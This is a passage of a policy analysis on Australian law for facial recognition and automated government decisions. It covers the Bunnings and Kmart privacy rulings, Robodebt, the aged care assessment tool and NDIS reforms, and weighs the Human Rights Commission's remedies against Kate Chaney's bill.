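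The Commission has supported the moratorium during Finlay's term, but there is no clear evidence that she argued for it personally. Her July 2023 article does not mention it, and her July 2026 article does not mention facial recognition. She did sign a letter on a narrower subject, the federal government's own face-matching services.

### The federal identity-matching law

The Identity Verification Services Bill 2023 gave those services a legal basis. It authorised one-to-one matching to verify identity, and one-to-many matching only in specific circumstances, according to Hamilton, Nielfi and colleagues in *Bills Digest No. 24, 2023-24*. Biometric Update's *Critics of Australia's Identity Verification Services Bill want consistent privacy laws* reported that the one-to-many exception was for protecting people with a legally assumed identity, such as undercover officers.

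Finlay (2023), in *Identity Verification Services Bills*, welcomed the regulation but objected to its timing, because the Bill relied for many of its safeguards on the Privacy Act, which the government had not finished modernising. She wanted Parliament to complete the privacy reforms first or, failing that, to require a review after 12 months and then every year until the reforms passed. Santow was more willing to accept the Bill as it stood. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, he called its reliance on existing privacy law "a very weak, flimsy protection" but said it was better than nothing. Parliament passed the Bill in December 2023 without waiting for the reforms.

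The resulting law deals specifically with face matching and treats one-to-many searches more strictly than one-to-one checks, much as the Commission would wish. It governs the federal matching services but does not regulate a retailer's cameras.

### Bunnings and Kmart

Retailers want FRT mainly because some offenders keep coming back. Bunnings, a hardware chain, argued that it needed to protect staff and customers from violence and theft. Police have a different and perhaps stronger case. In Information Age's *Aussie police want AI, facial recognition to fight child abuse*, an analyst who works on child abuse cases asked why privacy should outweigh a child's right to be free of sexual abuse, and complained that the government had still not written rules to allow the technology.

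Between November 2018 and 2021, Bunnings scanned the face of everyone who entered 63 stores in Victoria and New South Wales, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). The system compared each face with a watchlist and deleted those that did not match. Under the Privacy Act, a face template is sensitive information. A company generally needs consent to collect it, and the collection must be reasonably necessary. The Act makes exceptions, including for some responses to suspected unlawful activity or serious threats to safety.

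Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, ruled against Bunnings in November 2024. In *Facial recognition technology in retail settings after the Bunnings decision*, Kind explained that holding an image of a face even for milliseconds counts as collecting it. Bunnings had probably collected the information of hundreds of thousands of people without their knowledge. Kind also doubted that the system suited its purpose, because it could recognise only repeat offenders, a small part of the threat, and a mask could defeat it. She therefore concluded that the benefits did not justify the intrusion.

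The Administrative Review Tribunal reversed the central finding on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). It agreed that Bunnings had collected sensitive information, but held that an exception applied, so the company did not need consent. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* sets out the reasons. Bunnings had a serious problem with violent repeat offenders, and its stores were large and sold axes and drills that could be used as weapons. The tribunal accepted that the intrusion on privacy was significant, but gave weight to the company's data security and to how little data it kept.

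Deleting the data promptly is a good answer to the fear that a shop will build a database of its customers. It does not protect a shopper whom the system wrongly matches, because the shop acts on the data when there is a match.

Although Bunnings won in part, the tribunal upheld the findings that it had failed to notify customers properly and lacked adequate policies. It also said the company should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment, according to the OAIC. Kind did not appeal, and told retailers to treat the decision as a case study rather than as approval to use facial recognition.

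Kind had also ruled against Kmart in August 2025 over its use of FRT in 28 stores between 2020 and 2022 to detect refund fraud. She found that, to catch a small number of people, Kmart had scanned everyone who came in, when less intrusive methods were available. Kmart's application for review is still before the tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027, according to OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*. Because refund fraud is less dangerous than violence, the case should show how far the Bunnings exception extends.

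### Is a dedicated law still needed?

The rulings weaken the claim in the Commission's 2023 submission that no legislation regulated FRT. The Privacy Act evidently did, even for a scan lasting milliseconds. A commentator in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* suggested that the Bunnings case arguably showed the system working as intended. The tribunal also found that existing law called for a risk assessment, similar to the first step in the Model Law.

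The case also took a long time. Bunnings began scanning in 2018, the regulator opened its investigation only after the consumer group CHOICE looked into retailers' use of FRT, and the final ruling came more than four years after the scanning stopped. The Privacy Commissioner and the tribunal applied the same Act to the same stores and reached opposite conclusions on consent. The next retailer must still judge for itself whether its crime problem is serious enough to justify FRT. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* is more pessimistic about where those judgements will lead. That pessimism seems excessive given the duties the tribunal upheld, but a retailer that assesses its own system has an obvious interest in approving it.

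A dedicated law would still require weighing privacy against safety, but it could make companies do this before they start scanning. It could also make them test for unequal error, an issue that the Bunnings dispute over consent, notice and proportionality did not settle. Parliament could do much of this by amending the Privacy Act, as opponents of an AI Act would prefer. The government promised new protections on facial recognition in 2023 but had not implemented them when LSJ's *When is facial recognition technology lawful?* discussed the Bunnings ruling in 2026. In a survey that the OAIC cited, the share of Australians who consider facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks rose from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026.

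The case for new law is strongest in policing, where a false match can do the most harm. The Privacy Act does not cover state police forces, so the retail rulings do not govern when they may search for a face. State parliaments would have to pass much of the legislation needed to fill that gap, and a federal AI Act might not cover those forces.

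## Government automated decisions after Robodebt

The federal Parliament has little power over state police, but it makes the rules for federal agencies, and people usually cite Robodebt as the reason to tighten those rules. From 2016 to 2019, the scheme used a simple calculation, not machine learning, to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing.

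### How income averaging created false debts

Unemployment benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax records the government used to check them mostly gave a total for the year. If the total did not match what someone had reported, the system sent them a request for an explanation. If they did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result.

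Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no other income. She reports all of this correctly. She has earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above A$150, the system calculates that each of her payments was too high by half of A$850, or A$425. Over 13 fortnights, that adds up to a debt of A$5,525, even though she owes nothing.

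Averaging is reliable only for people with steady incomes, and many people who move on and off benefits do casual or seasonal work. Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches by hand and could ask an employer for pay records. The scheme left recipients to find payslips that might be several years old.

### Illegality, harm and cost

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Social security law required the government to look at what people earned in each fortnight, which an average of their income could not establish.

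In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging of this kind did not fit the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved the following year nonetheless said that the law did not need to change. In 2018 an outside firm's draft opinion was also unfavourable, and the department never asked the firm to finalise it. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

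In her policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), the independent federal MP Kate Chaney writes that Robodebt affected more than 400,000 people. Many had low incomes. The harms she lists are financial hardship, mental distress and, in some cases, links to self-harm and suicide. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, of which the government had collected about A$750 million. The government had expected the scheme to save billions, but the Royal Commission calculated that the scheme lost about A$565 million. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

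### Would the Commission's remedies have stopped Robodebt?

The Australian Human Rights Commission's remedies for automated government decisions come from Santow's 2021 report, which recommended an impact assessment before an agency deploys a system, notice to the people affected, reasons for decisions, merits review, an audit of current uses, and a ban on automated decisions for which the agency cannot give reasons. During Finlay's term, the Commission's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2025) urged the government to adopt the relevant recommendations.

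Several of these duties, as set out in the 2021 report, apply to decisions that involve AI, and on a narrow reading they would not cover a rule that divides income by 26. The 2025 submission recommends impact assessments and notice whenever agencies use automated decision-making, "especially" with AI. This wording is better because a law limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt.

An impact assessment would have come at the right time. Under the 2021 proposal, an agency would have to check that legislation authorises the system and consult the people most likely to be affected. A welfare lawyer who saw the hypothetical woman's case would have found the mistake quickly. But officials already had advice on the legal question and went ahead anyway. If the same officials had written the assessment and kept it to themselves, they would probably have ignored it too. A published assessment that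 involved outsiders would have had a real chance of stopping the scheme.

A letter notifying the woman that a computer had calculated her debt would have helped much less, because it would not have shown her that the calculation was wrong. It might, however, have helped people with the same complaint find one another sooner.

Written reasons would have helped her more. Section 25D of the Acts Interpretation Act 1901 applies where another Act entitles someone to written reasons, and requires the decision maker to set out the important findings of fact and the evidence for them. Santow's report proposed amending the section to make clear that it covers automated decisions, and letting the person request a technical explanation that an expert could check. An honest statement of reasons would have shown her that the agency believed she earned A$1,000 in a fortnight when she was unemployed, and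 that its only evidence was her annual income divided by 26. She could have disproved that figure at once. But this remedy depends on people asking for reasons and then disputing them, and many Robodebt recipients simply paid.

Merits review was already available under Robodebt, and it worked for some people who used it. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have led to a more public and authoritative ruling, but the department did not appeal and continued to issue debts to everyone else. Merits review can correct individual decisions, but it cannot stop a scheme if officials treat each loss as an isolated case.

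An audit could have stopped Robodebt if the auditor had been independent and had full access to information about the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017, but the Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Finlay also supported a ban on decisions without reasons, which is aimed at opaque models. It would have made no difference to Robodebt, because the agency could have explained its method in a sentence.

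A later case strengthens the argument for repeated audits, because an assessment before deployment cannot catch a system that becomes unlawful afterwards. According to Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Targeted Compliance Framework*, the Ombudsman found that agencies had unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments with the help of automated processes. The Ombudsman titled the investigation *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*.

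### The aged care tool that assessors could not override

The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) determines how much support the government will fund for an older person who needs care at home. A human assessor collects and enters information about the person. One algorithm then assigns a funding level, and another rates how urgently the person needs help. The funding algorithm is rules-based, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*, so it is closer to Robodebt than to machine learning.

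The tool became mandatory in November 2025, and assessors could not change its results. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that some people who asked for a reassessment because their health had worsened received less support. By the time a Senate inquiry examined the tool, the department had received 834 requests for internal review, compared with the 200,000 or more assessments it counted in 2024–25. The number of requests is a poor measure of error because, according to Chaney, a reviewer could only reassess the person and put the new answers through the same tool, which gave people little reason to ask for a review.

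On 22 April 2026 the Human Rights and Age Discrimination Commissioners responded to the Ombudsman's decision to investigate. Finlay was one of the two, but the statement does not quote her individually. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) raised concerns about reports that reviewers could not override the tool and that people might struggle to get an effective review. The Commissioners also warned that proxies for age could lead to unequal results. They did not call the IAT unlawful or ask the government to suspend it.

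By June the government had begun a rapid review of the algorithm. SBS News' *Never seen anything so complicated* (2026) reported the review alongside the case of a man who died after the system rated him a low priority. His case shows how little time some applicants have for a review, though a single case cannot show how often the priority ratings are wrong.

The Ombudsman published the investigation's findings on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, and said that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box". The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results. The investigation did not test whether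 the tool's clinical results were correct, or how often it gave people the wrong outcome. The finding is therefore strong evidence of poor safeguards but much weaker evidence about the tool's accuracy.

In The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the MP Monique Ryan said the department had argued that human assessors are to blame when the tool goes wrong, and that this missed the point. The department later added a function for editing assessments, which an expert criticised in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing helps if the assessor entered something incorrectly, but it offers no honest solution if the answers are accurate and the formula gives them too little weight.

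The Commission's remedies work differently here because the problem lay in the law itself, not in officials ignoring it. The law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decision. An impact assessment would probably have identified this before launch, since the Commission wants assessments to examine human oversight, but Parliament would still have had to act on the warning. Better reasons for decisions would have shown families which answers counted most. The ban on unexplained decisions might not have applied, because a fixed rule can be explained even if an agency explains it badly. Merits review would have helped only if the reviewer could replace the result.

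The IAT is therefore a good example of why human override should be a separate legal requirement. In 2026 the Senate passed a private member's bill to amend the Aged Care Act so that the tool would support assessors' professional judgement without replacing it. Its supporters included Senators Anne Ruston, Penny Allman-Payne and David Pocock. The bill had yet to pass the House of Representatives, and in October the Ombudsman found that assessors still could not override the tool.

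The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, which should report in the first half of that year.

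### Consistency, speed and cost

The government has a serious case for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision-making by government*, relied partly on a 2004 study by the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, which found that complex and frequently amended legislation makes human error likely. High staff turnover, limited training and work pressure make errors more likely. A well-designed system can apply the same rules to everyone, make some decisions almost instantly and cope with sudden increases in demand.

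Speed matters in aged care too. According to the ANAO, about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said at a press conference in August 2026 that the government had reduced waiting times and improved accuracy (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Minister Butler, doorstop*, 2026). But the people in the queue were waiting for a human assessor, so letting that assessor correct an obviously wrong result should add little to the wait.

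The claim about accuracy is harder to judge. The department told the Ombudsman that it had tested the IAT's questions in 22,000 live trials in 2023 and used data from later assessments to change the funding algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

Human assessors are also inconsistent, which is probably the best objection to an unrestricted override. Two assessors may visit the same person and recommend different support. Automation removes that difference, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. Suppose a second woman earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid that income while she was on benefits. Income averaging gives her the same A$5,525 debt as the first woman. The debt is correct for the second woman but completely wrong for the first, because averaging ignores when each of them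 earned her income.

Letting assessors override the tool need not bring back all the inconsistency it removed. The law could require assessors to record why they overrode a result, and the department to publish how often they did. If one office overrode the tool far more often than others, someone could investigate. A high override rate everywhere would suggest that the formula needed changing.

Cost is a harder issue. The department says that aged care funds are limited and that standard assessments distribute them fairly. If assessors used overrides mostly to increase support, the government would have to spend more or make others wait longer. That constraint might justify a budget limit or a high threshold for overrides, but it is a weak reason to keep a result that everyone involved agrees is wrong.

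### Automated judgement in the NDIS

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with disability. As introduced, a 2026 bill to reform the scheme allowed computer systems to go beyond applying fixed rules and make "evaluative determinations", which iTnews explained as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Unlike checking someone's age, deciding whether a particular support is reasonable for a particular person may require all three.

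Santow, who now co-directs the Human Technology Institute, objected that the bill would let the minister automate decisions that normally rely on human judgement. He wanted much better safeguards against incorrect or unlawful decisions, and said that automated NDIS decisions would instead become harder to review. The Attorney-General's Department had similarly warned in its 2024 paper that automating discretionary decisions may lead an agency to apply fixed criteria inflexibly when it should consider the merits of each case.

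The Commission's list would place some limits on such a system, but it does not specify which judgements a computer should never make. An impact assessment would cover whether the agency was automating a discretion, and a right to reasons would require the agency to explain the outcome, but neither would give a participant a human decision. Chaney warned in a March paper that even the Administrative Review Tribunal could only send an NDIS participant back for reassessment, and the agency would then run the tool again. If the new system works that way, the tribunal would be unable to replace a bad result it had identified.

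The government argued for the wider reforms mainly on cost. The May budget forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, according to SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026). That figure covers all the cuts, so it does not show how much automation would save. Parliament has since passed the new laws (NDIS website, 2026).

### The Attorney-General's framework and Chaney's bill

The Attorney-General's Department found 46 federal Acts that allow agencies to automate decisions, the oldest dating from 2001. Only some include safeguards. In 2023 the Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear path to review, plain explanations and access to the algorithms for independent experts. It also recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit these decisions.

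The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. Seven months later, its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarised the responses and said the department was still considering a framework. In mid-2026 iTnews reported that the government had made the framework one of five AI safety priorities and assigned the Attorney-General to develop it. Agencies still had no new legal duties at that point.

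A policy on the responsible use of AI in government, updated in December 2025, requires agencies to assess the impact of AI tools and name accountable officials. But Chaney points out that the policy is not legislation and does not cover systems without AI. That excludes most federal ADM, including Robodebt and the IAT.

Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill in 2026, and Ryan seconded it. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would put the Royal Commission's two recommendations into law across federal agencies. It would require agencies to disclose where they use ADM, provide human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a right to fast review. Chaney accepts that automation can make routine decisions faster and more consistent. The heads of national organisations for older people and people with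 disability have supported calls for safeguards. As an independent, Chaney needs votes from the major parties to pass the bill.

The bill grew out of Chaney's March paper, which overlaps heavily with the Commission's list. The last column below gives the views the Attorney-General's Department heard in its consultation. These views are not government commitments.

| The Commission's remedy | Chaney's March 2026 paper | Views in the Attorney-General's consultation |
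|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | A risk assessment that includes effects on human rights | Agencies should evaluate risks before using a system |
| Notice | For anyone affected by an automated decision | Notices should explain the extent of automation |
| Reasons | Plain English reasons, and a technical explanation on request | Explanations should be clear and meaningful |
| Merits review | For high-risk decisions, by a reviewer who can remake the decision | People should know how to seek internal and external review |
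| Audit of current uses | A public register and continuing checks | Agencies should disclose their use of ADM and keep monitoring it |
| No decision without reasons | Tools that cannot explain decisions may be unlawful | No specific proposal |

Chaney's version is stronger than the Commission's on human override and the power of reviewers, the two safeguards the IAT most clearly lacked. The Commission's is stronger on opaque models, because it would prohibit decisions an agency cannot explain. Chaney would give oversight to an independent body such as the Ombudsman, while the Commission prefers an AI Commissioner. The Ombudsman already investigates automated decisions, so expanding that office would probably be quicker, but Robodebt suggests that it would need more technical staff and more power to obtain documents.

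Public opinion appears to favour safeguards, although the evidence is limited. The department's survey had only 20 respondents, 85 per cent of whom thought it very important that a human could fix an error. Chaney's survey received 761 responses, and more than 80 per cent of respondents said they were uncomfortable with automated government decisions. All the responses came from Chaney's electorate, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond.

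Nobody outside government can tell how many systems a new law would cover. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published a study of the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to use ADM. Only four disclosed that they used it, according to iTnews. Nine more mentioned ADM without confirming that they used it, and none published a policy or guidelines on using it. The Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Tydd, recommended that agencies disclose the types of ADM they use and the decisions they apply it to. The government would not need a new law to order the audit that the Commission has wanted since 2021.
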